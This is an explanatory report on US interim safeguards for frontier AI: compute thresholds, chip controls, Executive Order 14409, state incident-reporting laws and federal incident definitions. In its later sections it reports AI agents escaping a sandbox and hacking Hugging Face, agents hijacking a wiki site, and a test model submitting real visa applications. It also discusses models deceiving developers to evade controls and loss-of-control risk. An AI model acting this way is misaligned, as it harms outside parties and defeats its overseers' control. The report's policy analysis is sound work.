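# Interim safeguards for advanced AI in the United States: monitoring frontier development and controlling advanced chips

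## What interim safeguards are and where the proposal came from

Interim safeguards are government measures meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI until lasting law is in place. In the United States, they are mostly steps that the president and federal agencies can take within one to three years under existing powers. They include monitoring what AI companies build, requiring those companies to take precautions, testing their models, and limiting who can buy the chips the models need. The safeguards usually target frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a handful of companies build such models.

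One reason to act before Congress does is that AI changes faster than governments write rules, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. In 2024, for example, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that the cutoff would have been more or less obsolete within months had the bill become law. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run.

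Governments also cannot recall some AI technology once it has spread. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safety features. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Chips pose a milder version of the problem, because officials can block future shipments but cannot retrieve chips already delivered. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) argues in *On the Gladstone Report* that if capable models spread freely, a government that later wanted to contain even ordinary harms would have to police every device able to run one, whereas early on it only has to monitor chips, data centres and very large training runs. This seems the weightier of the two reasons, because slow lawmakers can sometimes catch up with a technology but cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

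### The Gladstone plan

The best-known proposal for interim safeguards appeared in March 2024, when Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) set out a programme for the State Department in *Defense in Depth*. The programme is commonly named after their company, Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefed officials on AI. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris had earlier founded an AI start-up, and Mark Beall had worked at the Defense Department. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at their early briefings tended to agree that the risks were significant but say that another department was responsible for them. The brothers eventually won a $250,000 contract from the State Department bureau that deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

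The plan addresses two dangers. Someone might use an AI system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or developers might lose control of a system more capable than they are. Harris and colleagues thought that a race among the leading companies made both dangers worse, because companies benefit from building faster and have little reason to spend on security, so they did not expect the companies to solve the problem alone.

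The first of the plan's five "lines of effort" is a four-part set of interim safeguards that the executive branch could put in place within one to three years.

The AI Observatory would be the government's centre for tracking frontier development, evaluating threats and sharing its findings with other agencies. Mowshowitz saw little reason to object to this part unless someone wanted the government to be caught unprepared.

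The plan would model mandatory safeguards for developers on the voluntary policies that companies such as Anthropic had already published, which tie stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities. It would extend such duties across the AI supply chain. The plan listed four existing laws that might provide the authority, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence, with the caveat that these laws might not apply. The fallback was to ask companies to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz doubted that the leading developers would agree to pause at the suggested level of computing power, or that cloud providers would help.

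An interagency AI Safety Task Force would coordinate these duties and oversee compliance. (The task force that the government announced in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, is a separate creation.)

The last part of the plan was a set of controls on the AI supply chain, covering chips, cloud computing and the models themselves. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The plan built on this policy and also suggested that the government explore tying export licences to on-chip technology that would reveal whether a chip was being used in a large training run.

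The time gained would go to the second and third lines of effort, which cover emergency planning and safety research. Congress would take over from about the fourth year, creating a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license the development and release of models, and establishing civil and criminal liability for harm. In the last stage, a treaty would set out international safeguards, an agency would verify that countries comply, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the chip supply.

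The proposal describes light emergency measures followed by heavy regulation, but Mowshowitz, who worked through the longer text, observed that the interim duties on developers were meant to be mostly the same as the permanent ones. If so, the executive branch would be imposing much of the final regime before Congress had voted on it.

### Breakout timelines

Harris and colleagues used the "AI breakout timeline" to decide how strict controls should be. This is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. In nuclear arms control, breakout time similarly means how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Planners first decide how much warning the government needs, then work out how much computing power can safely go without a licence or other controls. For example, the plan describes a regulatory regime that would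 keep the breakout timeline for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

A rough calculation shows what such a target demands. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If C is the training compute, N the number of chips, s the rated speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, the training time is

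T = C ÷ (N × s × u).

An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of early 2024, has a rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and a third of that is a plausible working rate. At that rate, performing as many operations in eighteen months (about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds) would take roughly 1,350 chips. Ten times as many chips could finish in under two months. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay put Meta's holdings for 2024 at 350,000.

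The calculation also shows that better algorithms would weaken the measure. If they halve the operations needed, the same 1,350 chips can do the job in nine months, and the government must halve the permitted number to keep the same warning time. According to TIME, the plan accepted that algorithmic progress might eventually make it impractical to limit AI through computing power. It raised the idea of blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this could hurt American industry and might prove unworkable. Under the plan, regulators would be expected to choose their own targets and revise them.

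### How the plan was made and received

The team worked for thirteen months and consulted more than two hundred people in the American, British and Canadian governments and at cloud providers, safety organisations and frontier AI companies. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that the team had sought out sceptics of AI risk as well as worried researchers, and that weapons experts from across the US government had looked for flaws in the recommendations.

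The plan was not government policy. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN, Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. A White House spokesperson responded by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI.

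The evidence behind the plan was weaker than the number of interviews suggests. Its most widely repeated figure was a 4 to 20 percent chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. One of the Harris brothers later said that only five to ten people had supplied those estimates. Mowshowitz, who largely agreed with the plan's view of the danger, thought the interviews would not persuade an informed sceptic, because the text offered alarming remarks from a few anonymous employees and no count of how many of the two hundred shared their view. It also did not help the plan's credibility that Beall left to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the plan came out.

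Press coverage focused on a legal ceiling on training compute, which the plan proposed for its later, legislative stage. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt it without some outside shock. The plan's sample scheme put models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a tier too dangerous to develop for the time being. By the estimate given above, GPT-4, then a year old, already belonged in that tier. Mowshowitz supported the idea of tiers but thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic ceiling. Gladstone's team replied under the essay that all the thresholds were worked examples, not recommendations. Even if so, readers will treat a number in a government-commissioned plan as a proposal, as Mowshowitz pointed out in response.

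The interim measures were better received. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas, was near. He nonetheless told Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, that securing the supply chain was a good recommendation. His response suggests that one can support parts of the first stage without accepting the forecast that motivated it.

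### Objections and replies

Many critics thought the risk too speculative to justify new powers. Responding to AI extinction warnings in 2023, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, said "there's no science in X risk" and wanted attention on harms that people already suffer. Harris and colleagues conceded in the plan that there was no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, but replied that there was none that it would behave safely either. They added that the companies closest to the technology expected AGI within about five years, though they admitted that those companies have reasons to exaggerate.

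Events since 2024 have weakened part of this objection. That year, the plan listed autonomous discovery of unknown software flaws among its dangers, and VentureBeat reported that no AI system was yet fully capable of the attacks the plan described. By April 2026, Winter and Bullock were citing reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of such flaws, many of them critical. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026). In one, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents provide little evidence about extinction risk, but they mean that the case for safeguards on cyber capabilities and containment no longer rests on a forecast.

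Harm to competition is a harder objection, and the plan partly conceded it. The plan argued that its measures would not affect most American AI work, that some loss of speed is acceptable to avoid passing risks on to everyone else, and that better security would help the United States by keeping rivals from stealing its models. It also acknowledged that regulation could "prove harmful" if AI developed more slowly than expected, and that overregulation might strengthen foreign chip makers. Its position on open weights had less support. Allen asked whether a ban would simply move open-source developers to Europe, and the Biden administration advised against restricting the wide availability of weights, according to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*.

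The argument is now about China. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models over cyber risk. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2 a day later, too soon for the restriction to have produced it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. The episode does suggest that restricting an American model improves safety less when a close substitute is free to download.

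The same episode bears on the fear of concentrated state power. The administration lifted its restrictions without explaining why or what had changed, and it took no comparable step against an OpenAI model of similar capability. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models, but warns that vetting gives no assurance of safety if the verdict depends on a developer's relations with the White House. The Gladstone plan does not fully address this problem. Its emergency powers would let a regulator suspend licences or halt development generally, and companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified. But Mowshowitz noted that the plan did not address what he considered the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments tend to do it badly and that large companies learn to bend it to their advantage.

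Winter and Bullock try to avoid choosing between acting early and waiting. They argue that governments should hold off on restrictive rules for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate later, because hiring experts, setting up secure channels for information and drafting lawful powers takes years. They favour reporting duties, whistleblower protection and government testing of models, all of which place little burden on developers. The Observatory would meet that standard, but the mandatory safeguards probably would not until a clear danger appeared. Bullock (2026) concedes that a libertarian would see this as giving the government the power to regulate and trusting it not to invent reasons to use it. To guard against this, they propose limiting what Congress delegates and keeping agencies answerable to Congress and the White House, though that accountability looks less reassuring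 after June 2026.

Industry has also moved towards federal oversight, with OpenAI and Anthropic both publishing proposals. Under Anthropic's, the government would test models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds OpenAI's proposal far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure a model's danger.

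### Agencies and legal instruments

Five federal bodies are responsible for much of the work on interim safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, including the rules on which AI chips need a licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests frontier models; its British counterpart has ten times its funding, according to Bullock. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects classified government networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also designates the models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend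 their systems. The Treasury administers financial sanctions and leads federal work on the cybersecurity of banks.

These bodies' powers depend on the legal instrument behind them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote and can take effect at once, but it can use only powers granted by the Constitution or a statute, and the next president can revoke it. An agency rule can bind companies directly, but a statute must authorize it. The agency must normally publish a draft and consider comments, which takes months or longer, and opponents can challenge the rule in court. A statute is a law passed by Congress, normally with the president's signature. It can create new powers, agencies and crimes, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

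Acting on President Biden's executive order, BIS proposed an early safeguard, a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and the measures protecting their weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required only an email every few months from each of about five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not oppose the idea, while some conservatives objected to its legal basis in the Defense Production Act. President Trump then revoked the order, and BIS abandoned the rule. A statute would have survived the change of president. But if the statute had defined a frontier model, only Congress could have updated the definition, so Winter and Bullock would leave the definition to an agency.

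## Choosing which models and developers to monitor

Congress or an agency, in defining a frontier model, has to choose a trigger, which is the fact about a model or company that brings it under oversight. The usual candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the abilities of the finished model, and the size of its developer. A poor choice leaves officials unaware of a dangerous model or gives them too much paperwork about harmless ones.

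### Training compute

Most existing rules rely on training compute. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

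*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the governor after the SB 1047 veto, explains the attraction of selecting models by the number of operations used to train them. There are fairly authoritative methods for counting operations, the companies that run data centres may be able to check the count, and a developer can estimate it before building the model. The last advantage is probably the most important, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The burden is also light because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes, the few companies able to carry out frontier training runs do so only once or twice a year.

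The count itself is simple. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. About two of the six operations go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the weights. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

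Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The model's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one. A model of the same size would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

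At 40 percent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100 chips would take about 58 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Together they perform 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes 5 × 10^6 seconds. The same cluster would pass the European threshold in under six days. A data-centre operator can hardly overlook a customer who uses 50,000 chips for two months, so outside checks are feasible. But twice as many chips would finish in a month, which leaves officials little time if they learn of a run only after it has started.

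### Why compute is a weakening proxy

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) already called training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a compute threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and models below the threshold remain safe, though the second condition is already in doubt.

One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from text and trains it further by rewarding good answers. This method produced the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. These models were plainly at the frontier, but thresholds designed before they appeared would have missed them, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature can include reinforcement learning when it counts training computation,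 but this may not help much. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the extra training can improve performance a great deal while using very little computation.

Reasoning models also improve when they compute for longer on each question. Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a tenfold increase in computation at the time of use improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times the normal computation per task would therefore perform roughly like one trained with 10^26.8 operations, since 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. By the same rule, a model of Llama's size would need only about four times the normal computation per task to match one trained with 10^26.

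These figures are rough, because the exchange rate ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the research behind the rule, and many techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra computation is wasted. Ord expected the plateaus to come at higher levels of computation in future, however, because OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. He thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, released in early 2025, might already outperform a system trained with 10^26 operations while technically remaining below that threshold. The gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking seems to be another such task, since an attack either works or fails, so this weakness is a particular problem for a government worried about cyberattacks.

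*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends a measure that includes computation at the time of use. Ord objects that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. That seems right, because a developer cannot report in advance how much computation its customers will use. He proposes instead covering every model above 10^26, plus those above a lower threshold such as 10^24 if their developers have trained them to benefit from long computation. He admits that this would be more complex and less clear-cut. Governments have not tried it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the American, European and British approaches and found that none attached duties to computation at the time of use.

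Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's developer counts only its own operations, although much of the model's ability comes from someone else's training run. The NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned on 8 September that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. It is also unclear which operations to count when a firm adapts an open model. If the rule includes the original developer's operations, a tiny company could become a frontier developer by making a minor adjustment to a large model. If the rule excludes them, the firm may never come near the threshold.

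Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold, just as they shorten breakout timelines. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling about fourfold a year, but part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which do not change the number of operations training requires.

The other condition in *The Closing Window* is that training needs large clusters. This could stop being true if developers learn to spread a training run across many small sites. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, by monitoring smaller ones, or by enlisting internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Monitoring smaller clusters would make the system more intrusive, and a competent developer might evade the internet providers' checks.

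Most of these errors involve models that fall below the threshold but may be just as capable as those above it. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is still very likely to be one the government should know about. The threshold therefore remains a sensible basis for a light duty, such as notifying the government of a planned training run, but not for concluding that models below it are safe.

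### The size of the developer

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulating companies instead of models. The frontier moves constantly, and if developers begin to update their models continuously, there may be no single finished model to measure. Officials can check a company's revenue in its accounts, and a rule that applies to the company can cover all its models, including unreleased ones.

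A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that company-level tests may cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A revenue test would also miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing. A test based on research spending would catch that laboratory, but outsiders would find it harder to verify.

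The White House accord, the voluntary pledge of 29 September 2026, applies to the companies whose leaders signed it, so no measurement is needed to decide which companies it covers. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories. A list of names is quick to draw up, but a new developer stays off it until somebody notices the company and persuades it to sign.

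### The capability test in Executive Order 14409

The federal government has chosen a capability trigger for its main programme. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides which models qualify as covered frontier models after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

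This trigger is tied directly to the danger a model poses. It should cover a small distilled model that can break into protected networks, even if it cost little to train, and exclude a huge model with no hacking ability. The NSA can also adjust the test as models improve, without waiting for Congress to vote.

Its first weakness is that testing requires access to the model. The NSA can examine a released model, but it needs the developer's help with an unreleased one. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models". His remarks did not establish that companies had begun to supply any through the new programme, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The tests also have to keep up with the models' abilities. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that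 models were becoming too capable for the existing measures of hacking ability.

Outsiders also cannot check the result, since the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether they meet the threshold, and that the public has no opportunity to comment on the criteria. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label could lead to export controls, for which a legal analysis in WSGR Data Advisor (2026) considers designated models strong candidates.

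The government has a reasonable case for keeping its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But officials could still publish the general standard and get a second opinion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside validation. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The added step would take time, but the centres could look for mistakes without exposing the test.

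The rules became less clear in August, when officials showed companies the framework for carrying out the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defined a covered model as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but did not clearly define the last two terms. The White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the final document, so companies were working largely from memory, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026). The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the unresolved points.

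The closed-source condition, which does not appear in the executive order, undercuts the main advantage of a capability test. If two models are equally good at hacking, the framework leaves out the one that anybody can download. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy defended the omission in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying that voluntary cooperation before release "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. That is a fair point about foreign developers, but it does not explain why the framework excludes American ones. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. Nolan (2026) found in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some open-model developers do not welcome their exemption because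 they fear losing customers to closed models that appear to have government approval.

The benchmark also covers only cyber risks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which includes loss of control and help with biological and chemical attacks among the risks at the frontier. Strong general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, so a cyber test will probably catch some models that are dangerous in other ways, but it will not do so reliably. A developer could get a model below the threshold by weakening its hacking skills while leaving its knowledge of pathogens intact. A hacking benchmark can also show whether an AI agent is able to break out of a test environment, but not how likely it is to try, which matters for loss of control.

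Monitoring can also miss models that companies keep for themselves. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach were working on tests of an unreleased model, so the harm came before any release. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. It cites Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model and whose work the government cannot see. The order lets developers ask about models under development, but the institute says it is unclear whether this involves any government access or testing. It proposes that companies disclose any model that matches or exceeds their previous best on the classified benchmark, whether or not they plan to release it, with biological benchmarks added later.

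### Combining the triggers

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats compute and capability thresholds as complements, with compute as an initial filter for closer scrutiny. A developer planning a very large training run would notify the government, and tests of the finished model would then help decide whether stricter measures apply. Order 14409 includes only the second step, so the government may not know which models to ask for.

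A rule's coverage also depends on how it combines its criteria. If a rule requires both high compute and high revenue, it exempts small firms but misses a well-funded laboratory with no sales. A rule that accepts either high compute or dangerous capability covers more but requires more testing.

The table compares three hypothetical developers whose models would all pass the NSA's threshold. A large laboratory earns $10 billion a year and trains a closed model for sale with 2 × 10^26 operations. A small firm earns $20 million a year, adds 10^23 operations to an open model of Llama's size and publishes the new weights. A third company has no revenue, trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. The table assumes a revenue cutoff of $500 million and counts the operations behind the open model towards the small firm's total.

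| Trigger | Large laboratory | Small firm adapting an open model | Company using its model only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Yes, before training starts | No: the total is about 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes, if the company or its data-centre operator reports the run |
| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| Order 14409, with the reported August framework | Yes, but handing over the model is voluntary | No: the framework leaves out open models | Only if the company comes forward |
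| Both high compute and high revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Either high compute or dangerous capability, with a duty to report unreleased models | Yes | Yes, once somebody tests the model | Yes |

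## Collecting information from developers

Developers publish a good deal about a model on the day they release it, but by then they have often used it internally for weeks or months. A monitoring office needs to know what happens before release. It needs advance notice of large training runs and a record of who owns enough chips to carry them out. It also needs to know how companies use unreleased models, roughly how much of their AI research they have handed over to AI, whether anyone has broken into their systems, and when a model has done harm or escaped its controls.

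Compulsory reporting works well for information about training plans and chips. Only the developer knows what it will train next, and it has no commercial reason to tell anyone. There are only a few facts to report, so a form is enough, and data-centre operators can confirm some of them.

Internal use is harder to report on a form. A company may run an unreleased model as an agent with access to its code and servers, and the risk depends on what the model has permission to do and who checks its work. An outside assessor working inside the company can judge this better than an official reading a summary. The assessor can also better judge how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Officials care about this because a company whose models do most of the research might improve them faster than officials receive reports. No single figure captures AI's share of the research, since a model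 can write nearly all of a company's code while people still choose every experiment. Assessors and employees are likely to notice a shift in who makes the decisions before any statistic shows it.

The government should learn about security breaches both from companies, which can report the intrusions they detect, and from intelligence agencies, which may learn of others by watching the foreign governments behind them. Intelligence agencies are a poor source on American companies' own plans, however, because the law restricts spying on Americans. The law should require companies to report incidents on a short deadline and protect employees who report them when their employer does not.

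Voluntary briefings can cover any of these subjects and are quick to arrange, but the company chooses what to mention. In 2026 the results were uneven. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes a test in which a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a visa form but found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. Anthropic reported the incident to the government itself. OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In August, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called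 for mandatory ones, with a power to investigate serious incidents.

### Executive Order 14110 and the abandoned reporting rule

The federal government has compelled reports from AI developers before. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require them under the Defense Production Act. Companies training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe their plans, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

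Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. That equals the rated speed of 100,000 H100 chips, which could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half that size could train a reportable model in about two months, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster, so the government would have depended on the developer to report the training run.

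The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce was using the Act to compel these reports. BIS ran a pilot survey and in September proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have notified BIS of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Advance notice was important because a 29-day run can begin and end between two quarterly reports.

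BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and it never did. Federal policy has since relied largely on voluntary testing and partnerships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Order 14409 repeats some of the earlier order's tasks but makes developers' participation voluntary instead of mandatory.

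The loss matters most for training plans, because the state laws that followed do not require developers to give advance notice of a training run. It matters less for incidents, because the BIS proposal centred on training, security and test results, and quarterly reports would have been a slow way to learn of an incident such as an AI agent breaking into a server.

### What the states require

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws of the three states that have passed rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027.

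The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

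The duty to report incidents is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury, and the same applies to a loss of control. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft of its best model unless the theft led to physical harm or a catastrophe.

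The July breach of Hugging Face is an example of this gap. OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions against the company within hours, but the state said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The main reason appears to be that no one was killed or injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* partly attributes this to an exemption for safety evaluations, but that exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability.

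New York will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, and its law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Such audits address a weakness that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation found in California's law, SB 53. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) is more favourable. It sees SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. But it says California must strengthen its system for assessing models and make sure the government receives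 enough information about serious incidents.

Federal officials have no right to see what California receives. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the federal government, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. From January 2027, the public will get an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. Since the law covers so few companies, the summary will have to be vague to conceal which of them had an incident.

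Both industry and critics have pushed to widen the duty. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Recommendations published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and make companies more open about automated AI research. If adopted, the last of these would be the first American duty to directly address how much AI research is done by AI.

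### The federal incident protocol

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, to build a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and other problems. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for the task force to settle how the government should handle AI.

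A day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. They define a "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that the definition applies even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It excludes cases where an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one.

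This definition is far better than California's for an office that wants early warning. It would clearly include the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident so far, which SB 53's binding definition missed. Near-misses are more common than disasters, so officials can use them to see which safeguards keep failing before one fails badly. But the practices are voluntary, so companies may ignore the broader definition.

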